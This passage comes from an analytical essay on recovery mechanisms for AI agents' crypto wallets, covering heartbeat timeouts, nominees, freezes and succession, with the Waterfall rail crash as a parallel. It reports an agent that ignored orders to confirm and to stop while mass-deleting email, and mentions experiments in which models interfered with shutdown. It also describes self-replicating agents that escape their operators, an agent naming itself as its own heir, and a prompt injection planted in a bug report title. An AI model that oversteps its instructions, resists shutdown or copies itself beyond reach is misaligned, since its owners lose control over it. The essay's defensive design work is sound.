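Once the main receiver had failed, the craft could no longer receive a command to switch to the other one, so it had to be able to switch by itself. The case therefore doesn't show that the timer was a mistake. Neither case involves an AI agent or a person who gained from the switch.

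### Silence that someone causes

Anyone who would gain from a takeover has a motive to block the heartbeats, and the contract can't distinguish a blocked heartbeat from one that the agent never sent. The person might be a nominee, a deployer who runs an agent with other people's money, or someone with influence over either. As a rough rule, silencing the agent pays if

p × G > C

where p is the chance that the plan works, G is what the person could keep, and C is the cost, including the likely penalty. With p = 0.5, G = $50,000 and C = $10,000 (all invented), the expected gain is $25,000 and the temptation is real.

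Limiting the powers a nominee first receives reduces G. Under the limits suggested earlier, a dishonest nominee could send at most $6,000 before anyone noticed, so the expected gain would fall to $3,000, well below the cost. The nominee would also need a registered supplier as an accomplice.

Using several reporting routes lowers p and raises C. The agent could send its heartbeats through two network providers and also report to an outside monitoring company, and the contract could allow a takeover only if all of these fell silent. This helps less against deliberate blocking than against accidental faults, because a determined person can block several routes, so their chances of failure no longer multiply. Disagreement between the routes is still a useful warning, but one faulty route that keeps reporting a dead agent as alive could prevent a needed recovery.

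A challenge or cancellation window helps less if only the agent can use it, because whatever blocks its heartbeats may also block its response. This is another reason to let the chair of the company's board cancel a recovery.

The chair has to hear about the recovery in time. Polygon, a blockchain developer, documents a wallet-recovery tool in which a request stays publicly visible for at least 30 days while a monitoring service sends increasingly urgent emails. The request also fixes what will move and to whom, so anyone watching can work out the result before it happens. Suppliers won't wait 30 days, but the company could let the nominee pay approved invoices immediately and apply the long delay only to moving the balance.

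Guardians' approvals should also expire when the outage that prompted them ends. In privacy-ethereum's *Recovery Lifecycle*, each recovery request names the wallet and carries a serial number that the contract checks. Someone who silences the agent in June therefore can't reuse approvals that guardians gave during a real failure in March.

ERC-8181 includes only a timeout and a nominee, with none of these defences. The post on *ERC-8181* ends by asking readers whether the standard should specify something more elaborate, such as a multisig or a vote. In the meantime, a company could name as its nominee a separate contract that waits, notifies the chair and accepts objections before triggering recovery.

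### The way back

To limit the damage, the agent itself should read the wallet's current number after any long loss of connection, before it sends anything. This check would have saved the $3,000. On Thursday at noon, the agent would have found an 8 where it expected a 7, stopped all its payments, including those through the payment service, and alerted the company.

The agent shouldn't be able to reverse the takeover alone, because a thief with its old key could do the same. The nominee shouldn't decide alone either, because she may prefer to keep the wallet. In the invoice example, the agent could file an objection and the chair could decide, within a period the contract sets. If an agent has no principal, its creators need to name an arbiter before the outage.

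The arbiter first has to establish that the agent was working. The agent's own log is weak evidence, since the agent could have written it afterwards. The hosting company's outage notice and the records of other customers in the region are better evidence.

If the chair decides to restore the agent, the order of the steps matters:

1. Freeze the wallet and suspend the agent's access to the payment service, so that neither controller can add to the confusion.
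2. Match every payment from the wallet, the service and the bank to an invoice number. Here this reveals two duplicates worth $3,000, which the suppliers can refund or deduct from their next bills.
3. Add the director's payments and promises to the agent's memory, and delete the queue.
4. Give the agent a new key, raise the number to 9, and restore its earlier permissions and spending limits.
5. Have the agent pay a $1 test invoice, then lift the freeze.

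Each step depends on records that somebody made before or during the takeover.

| Record | Who should keep it | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's permissions and limits | The wallet contract | Restoring exactly the authority it had |
| Every payment, with its invoice number | The contract, the service and the bank | Finding duplicates |
| Promises to and disputes with suppliers | The agent, in a copy away from its server | Keeping agreements during the takeover |
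| Backups of the agent's memory, with fingerprints | A separate storage provider | Replacing a deleted memory and checking that it is genuine |
| The nominee's actions and reasons | The nominee, with a fingerprint in the contract | Bringing the agent up to date and settling disputes |

ERC-8181 already keeps part of this record. Antoine reports that it publishes an executor's old and new permissions whenever they change, so the company could look up the agent's earlier permissions value, 49, and restore it.

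Memory is harder to restore if a backup copy of the agent ran during the outage, because the backup and the original will have recorded different events. *ERC-8350*, a draft standard for records of agents' memories, requires each new entry to have the next serial number and include the fingerprint of the previous entry. If the backup and the original both try to add entry 41, the registry can accept only one, and the conflict reveals that there are two histories. Somebody still has to read both and decide what the agent should keep.

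None of this returns money that has already left the wallet. A blockchain payment is final unless the recipient sends it back. If the director had moved the $42,500 to her own account, the chair could restore the agent's key, permissions and memory, but the wallet would be empty, and the company would have to sue the director, using the records as evidence.

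## When recovery does not fire, or fires without effect

A switch that responds only to silence does nothing about an agent that does harm while still sending heartbeats. If the invoice agent starts paying a fraudster but still sends a heartbeat every hour, each heartbeat restarts the 72-hour countdown. The finance director never gains the right to claim the wallet, even though the contract has followed its rules.

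### Harm without silence

So `triggerRecovery` can't stop the rogue agent in the opening example of Antoine's article while its proofs keep arriving. Even if the heartbeats stopped the moment the agent went wrong, the call might come too late. At $1,000 an hour, the agent would empty a $50,000 wallet in 50 hours, but the director couldn't act until 72 hours had passed. Money would be left by then only if the agent spent less than about $694 an hour.

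A company that controls the server can silence a rogue agent by cutting the power. This stops the payments at once, and recovery lets the director claim the wallet three days later. This plan fails if the agent runs on a server the company can't reach, or if a thief has copied the key and sends proofs from somewhere else.

In late February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, described how her AI agent did harm without going silent. According to Krebs on Security (2026), she had told her OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting, but it began mass-deleting messages in her inbox. She ordered it from her phone to stop, but it carried on, and she had to run to the Mac mini to stop it. The account is her own and includes screenshots of her messages to the agent.

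An agent that is deleting email would pass most liveness tests because it is running, its credentials work, and it is completing actions quickly. Even a dead man's switch with a one-minute timeout would probably not have triggered. Yue could intervene because she noticed what was happening.

Her orders reached the agent as chat messages, so they worked only if the agent obeyed them. A kill switch should instead act on something outside the agent's control, such as the server's power supply or a freeze function in the wallet contract. In some experiments, AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, which is another reason to keep the switch out of the agent's reach.

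The guardians must also be able to freeze the wallet while the heartbeats continue. If they can freeze it only after a day of missed heartbeats, then the freeze, like the takeover, can't stop an agent that is still sending them. Letting a single guardian freeze the wallet at any time solves this, but it will cause an occasional needless freeze and some late fees.

Someone still has to notice the problem. Krebs on Security reports that Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional security tester, has warned about OpenClaw control pages that owners have left open to the internet. An intruder can use such a page to read the agent's credentials and to filter or rewrite messages before the owner sees them. A company that learns about payments only from its agent could miss a fraud. It should get payment alerts directly from the blockchain and the bank, and keep a daily spending limit to cap losses until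 someone reads the alerts.

### The pedal at Waterfall

At about 7:14 on 31 January 2003, a passenger train from Sydney overturned on a curve near Waterfall, New South Wales. The driver and six of the 47 passengers died. The NSW Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall Railway Safety Investigation* found that the train had entered the curve at about 117 km/h. The speed limit on the curve was 60 km/h, and the train would overturn at about 110 km/h. The driver had probably collapsed shortly after leaving the station, with the train at full power.

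The train's deadman system should have applied the brakes. A driver kept them off by either twisting a handle or holding a foot pedal in its middle position. Pressing the pedal too hard or too lightly would stop the train.

The driver weighed about 118 kg. Investigators had police volunteers of his height and weight act unconscious in a simulator, then repeated some of the tests on a moving train. A person of more than 110 kg, with both feet forward on the pedal, could hold it in position with the weight of their legs alone. This was possible partly because the pedal took less force to hold than to set. In measurements on six pedals, a driver needed 84 to 96 newtons to set the pedal, but it stayed set until the force fell to between 39 and 54 newtons.

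The ministry says the driver's legs probably kept the brakes off. But according to Research Data Australia, the Special Commission of Inquiry determined that he had suffered a sudden cardiac arrest and that the static weight of his legs had kept the pedal set.

The deadman equipment wasn't broken. Drivers had checked it every day and maintenance staff every 90 days, and it passed its tests after the accident. The only documented check of the pedal was to press it until an indicator light came on. This confirmed that a foot could hold the brakes off, but not that the brakes would come on if the driver fell unconscious with a foot still on the pedal.

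The railway had known about the weakness for 14 years. In November 1988, an instructor reported that the weight of his legs would hold the pedal. The manufacturer first replied that it couldn't reproduce the problem, then accepted in 1991 that a driver weighing more than 115 kg could in theory hold the pedal this way. Letters and risk assessments followed, but no one made the pedal safer.

Some drivers also reportedly defeated the system deliberately by wedging the stick of a signal flag between the desk and the pedal. Investigators found marks consistent with this in the crashed train and in all 29 other cars they sampled. Maintenance workers may have made some of the marks, but the investigators thought drivers were more likely to have made them.

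The train overturned about 70 seconds after full power was applied. A vigilance system requires the driver to do something at intervals. According to a study for the Special Commission, the vigilance system already fitted to some other trains would have slowed this one in time. The ministry still warned against relying on such a system alone, because a train could reach a dangerous speed in less time than even a short vigilance cycle.

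### Heartbeats that outlast the agent

The pedal measured force on a plate, which was good evidence of a conscious driver only if nothing else produced the same force. Similarly, a heartbeat is good evidence of a working agent only if nothing else can send it.

Under ERC-8181, the company can follow Antoine's recommendation and authorize a monitoring program only to submit liveness proofs. This is good security because a thief who stole the program's key couldn't spend money with it, but it also means the proofs can continue after everything else has failed.

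Suppose the company runs a small heartbeat program on one server and the invoice agent on another. The agent's server fails, and the agent's signing key is lost with it. The heartbeat program has its own key and keeps submitting proofs every hour, so the director can never call `triggerRecovery` and the $50,000 stays where it is. If both servers had failed, she could have claimed it after three days.

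Here the latest liveness proof shows only that the heartbeat program was running, not when the agent was last in a known good state, as Antoine describes it. The director can solve the problem by having someone switch that program off and then waiting 72 hours, but she has to know that the program exists and who can reach it. The company should record both facts in advance.

This separation can happen without anyone planning it, because people have a reason to fake a signal that is a nuisance to produce. An engineer tired of false alarms during long tasks might add a script that sends a heartbeat every hour regardless of the agent's state. Train drivers had complained of strain injuries from holding the deadman controls, which may be why some used flagsticks to hold them in place.

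Tying the proof to useful work makes it harder to fake. Each day, the agent could use its payment key to pay a $1 test invoice to a supplier account that the company owns. The contract would restart the 72-hour countdown only when that day's invoice is paid, and would use hourly heartbeats only for alerts. The surviving heartbeat program couldn't pay the invoice, so the director could claim the wallet between 48 and 72 hours after the agent failed.

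This remedy has a limit similar to the vigilance system's, since an agent can do a lot of damage between daily tests. It also doesn't detect fraud, because an agent that is paying a fraudster can still pay the test invoice.

### Nobody to claim the wallet

The train at Waterfall had a second safeguard, a guard at the rear who could apply the emergency brake. He said he didn't realise the train was out of control until it failed to brake at the usual place, when it was too late. The railway had relied on guards to step in but hadn't trained them to recognise a speeding train. Speed alone was also a poor warning on that stretch, where at least 37% of trains broke the limit that month. A finance director who gets an alert every time a server restarts may likewise mistake an alert about a real failure for another routine one.

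A nominee can also be unavailable. The director may have died, lost her key or stopped reading the email address that receives the alerts. The contract lets her claim the wallet from Thursday morning, but it can't submit the claim for her. Her right to claim doesn't expire, but the suppliers' bills stay unpaid if she never uses it.

The speculative *Agent Inheritance Protocol* considers an agent that keeps working after its principal has gone. The paper plays out the moves of defenders and attackers with the help of language models. In its scenario, principals disappear because they die, they lose their keys, or the members of a DAO lose interest. A switch that monitors the agent never triggers, because the agent is still running. The agent's models and memory change over the years, and its behaviour may drift from what the principal wanted, with nobody left to correct it.

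The paper describes a fictional Ethereum standard, dated 2035, that addresses this problem. Every agent must have a human owner and a named heir. After the owner's death, the heir has a set period to claim the agent. If the heir doesn't, verified humans vote on a new steward, and if too few of them vote, the agent passes into common ownership. The paper then presents rounds of attacks on these rules. In the last round, an agent hires people to pass identity checks on its behalf and names a disguised wallet of its own as the heir, which in effect lets it inherit itself.

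The company can set an order of succession that doesn't depend on a registry of deaths. The contract could let the finance director claim the wallet after 72 hours of silence, her deputy after 96, and the outside accountant after 120. The deputy wouldn't have to prove that the director had died or lost her key. But each reserve nominee adds another key that a thief could steal, and reserves can also disappear without anyone noticing.

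Let each nominee have a 5% chance per year of becoming permanently unavailable, independently of the others. If nobody checks for five years, the chance that a single nominee has gone is:

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 22.6%

If the company checks every three months and replaces anyone who has gone, the chance just before the next check is only:

1 − 0.95^(1/4) ≈ 1.3%

| Who can claim | No checks for five years | Checks every three months |
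|---|---|---|
| One nominee | 22.6% | 1.3% |
| One nominee and one reserve | 5.1% | 0.02% |

The table gives the chance that nobody is left to claim the wallet. With these invented figures, regularly checking on one person works better than having an unchecked reserve.

AWS's *Operational recovery and consumption monitoring*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business for companies that run AI agents, describes the same neglect. Companies don't update their emergency contact lists, so the lists name people who have left their roles. Some companies keep their emergency instructions on systems that depend on the failed agent. Others build a recovery procedure for each component but never test the procedures together. The guidance gives no figures on how often this happens. It recommends rehearsing the whole recovery away from the live systems.

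The company could test recovery for the invoice agent by setting up a copy of the wallet on a test network with a one-hour timeout and stopping the copied agent without warning the director. She would have to see the alert, find the instructions, claim the wallet and pay a test invoice. The engineers would then check that the agent's old key no longer worked. Because the copy uses a different key, she should also sign a harmless message with her real one.

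A drill can be too narrow, like the daily test of the pedal. If the engineers always stop the agent and its heartbeats together, they won't find out whether the heartbeat program keeps running without the agent. In some drills they should stop the agent, leave the heartbeats running, and see how long it takes anyone to notice.

Somebody also has to fix the faults a drill reveals. AWS warns that companies often file incident reviews without changing anything, and the railway's 14 years of correspondence is an extreme example. After Waterfall, NSW Parliament's *Transport Legislation Amendment (Implementation of Waterfall Rail Inquiry Recommendations) Bill 2005* (2005) tried to make follow-up compulsory. It aimed to have all 127 of the Special Commission's recommendations implemented, with quarterly progress reports from the rail safety regulator. A company could give each fault a deadline and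 a named person to fix it, and have the board check the list.

Monitoring can fail too. The train at Waterfall carried two data loggers, but nobody had put them into service. If the program that alerts the director stops, she can't tell, because she also receives no alerts when all is well. A weekly test alert that she has to acknowledge is more reliable than a message every morning whose absence would indicate a fault, because few people would notice a missing routine email. The test is even more reliable if another company's service sends it and contacts her deputy when she doesn't respond.

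### What a takeover leaves running

Even when the right person claims the wallet at the right time, the takeover may change little, because the agent's program may still be running and, like the invoice agent that came back after its outage, may still hold passwords that work. The public record of a recovery shows only that someone used the recovery function, although Antoine calls it the clearest possible signal that autonomous operation has ended.

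| What may continue | Who can end it | What may go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The running program | Whoever controls the server | The agent may have rented a server that nobody at the company can reach |
| Passwords and access tokens | Each outside service | The director may miss one, or a service may be slow to cancel it |
| Copies of the agent | Whoever hosts each copy | The company may not know that they exist |

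Cancelling credentials by hand is unreliable when there are many of them. If the agent has 15 and the director has a 98% chance of dealing correctly with each, she has about a 26% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁵) of getting at least one wrong.

Credentials that expire after a day limit the damage. A company system would renew them each morning, but only after checking that the agent still controls the wallet. Once the director has taken over, any credential she failed to revoke stops working within 24 hours. This does not cut off access that the company did not issue, such as an account the agent opened itself with a cloud provider.

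Some agents run without the machine owner's knowledge, so the owner couldn't have named a nominee for them. Krebs on Security reports that an attacker hid an instruction in the title of a bug report to Cline, an AI coding assistant. The attack installed OpenClaw, an agent with full access to the machine, on thousands of systems without their owners' consent.

### Where recovery loses its hold

The four levels that Qu and colleagues set out in March 2026 help show how much a takeover can achieve. The last two columns apply their scheme to a nominee who has gained control of one wallet.

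| Level | What the agent depends on | What the nominee gains | What stops the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A sponsor's accounts and servers | Very little, since the sponsor already controls the money | Ending the program or revoking its credentials |
| 2 | Its own money and one host | The money, and control of the agent's budget | Shutting down the host, whatever the agent's balance |
| 3 | Any of several hosts | One wallet, while copies with other wallets carry on | Taking down copies faster than new ones appear |
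| 4 | Any of several hosts, with strategies and code it can revise | Perhaps nothing, if the agent has moved the money elsewhere | No single person or company |

Recovery works best at Level 2, where the agent has money that its principal can't otherwise reach but still runs in one place. At Level 3 recovery starts becoming less effective, and how quickly depends on where the agent's copies keep their money.

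Qu and colleagues describe three ways to hold the funds of an agent's copies. If ten copies keep $50,000 in one shared wallet, a takeover recovers all of it. If each copy has its own wallet with $5,000, a takeover recovers $5,000. If each copy keeps $1,000 and passes the rest to a wallet it shares with the developer, taking over the shared wallet recovers $40,000 and leaves every copy with a budget.

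Waiting is also riskier at Level 3. If every copy makes one new copy a day, a single agent becomes eight during a 72-hour timeout.

The easiest time to intervene is therefore before the agent copies itself. The company can limit the agent's wallet to a list of registered suppliers that excludes cloud providers. For agents without such limits, Qu and colleagues suggest that providers watch for unusual automated purchases of computing power. They expect such central control to make self-sovereign agents rarer but not impossible. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* proposes containing these agents from outside, for example by having stablecoin issuers freeze their funds. This works only for money whose issuer can freeze it.

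Levels 3 and 4 are still mostly theoretical, and the two versions of the paper differ on how close agents are to reaching them. In March, Qu and colleagues wrote that benchmark results showed agents earning enough to cover their costs on a range of tasks. In the version dated 13 April, they saw only limited evidence that agents can support themselves for long. Both versions cite the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test on freelance projects. In April they added that even a leading agent completed only 2.5% of the projects, though models have improved since then.

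### An agent that its operator can still halt

*Internalising the Identity Primitive* gives a concrete list of what a supposedly unstoppable agent still depends on. The agent is a small neural network on a test version of the Solana blockchain, and the network's internal values come from the agent's private key. Nobody can change the programs that govern it any more, but the agent can take its next step only if four conditions hold:

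- Solana has to keep producing blocks.
- The agent's account has to stay above a minimum balance. Each step costs 10,000 lamports, the smallest unit of Solana's currency. Over a run of 168 steps, the balance fell from 12,000,000 lamports to 10,320,000. The minimum is 10,000,000, so the agent could have taken 32 more steps.
- A computer outside the blockchain has to produce a mathematical proof for every step, and somebody has to pay the transaction fee.
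- A designated key has to sign the information that the agent receives at each step.

In the test deployment, the operator ran the computer, paid the fees and held the designated key, so they could halt the agent by switching off the computer or withholding one signature. They could also let the balance run down, and the paper reports a test in which the blockchain rejected a step from an agent whose balance was too low. But anyone else could top up the account and keep the agent going.

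The operator can halt this agent but can't recover its money, because no key can withdraw from the account. Only the charge for each step reduces the balance. The coins on the test network are worthless, but if the same design held real money, the remaining balance would be stuck in the account.

Halting also doesn't solve the problem of a stolen key. The thief would have the agent's full authority, and the protocol has no way to replace the key. For now, the only response is to abandon the agent's identity and create a new agent. The paper suggests that a later version could register a separate recovery key when the agent is created, whose holder would have a role much like a nominee's.

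The paper also describes possible extensions that would remove the operator's means of stopping the agent. If the agent could earn money, it wouldn't need anyone to fund it. Sealing its key in protected hardware, or splitting the key among several computers, would end the operator's control over the proofs. A committee could also replace the single designated key. Together with the ability to reproduce, these changes would create an agent that no single operator could halt.

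For this reason, the paper requires that a committee be able to vote to pause the agent before the agent is allowed to both earn and reproduce. Nobody has built that mechanism yet, and it would work only if enough committee members were reachable, still had their keys and noticed that something was wrong.
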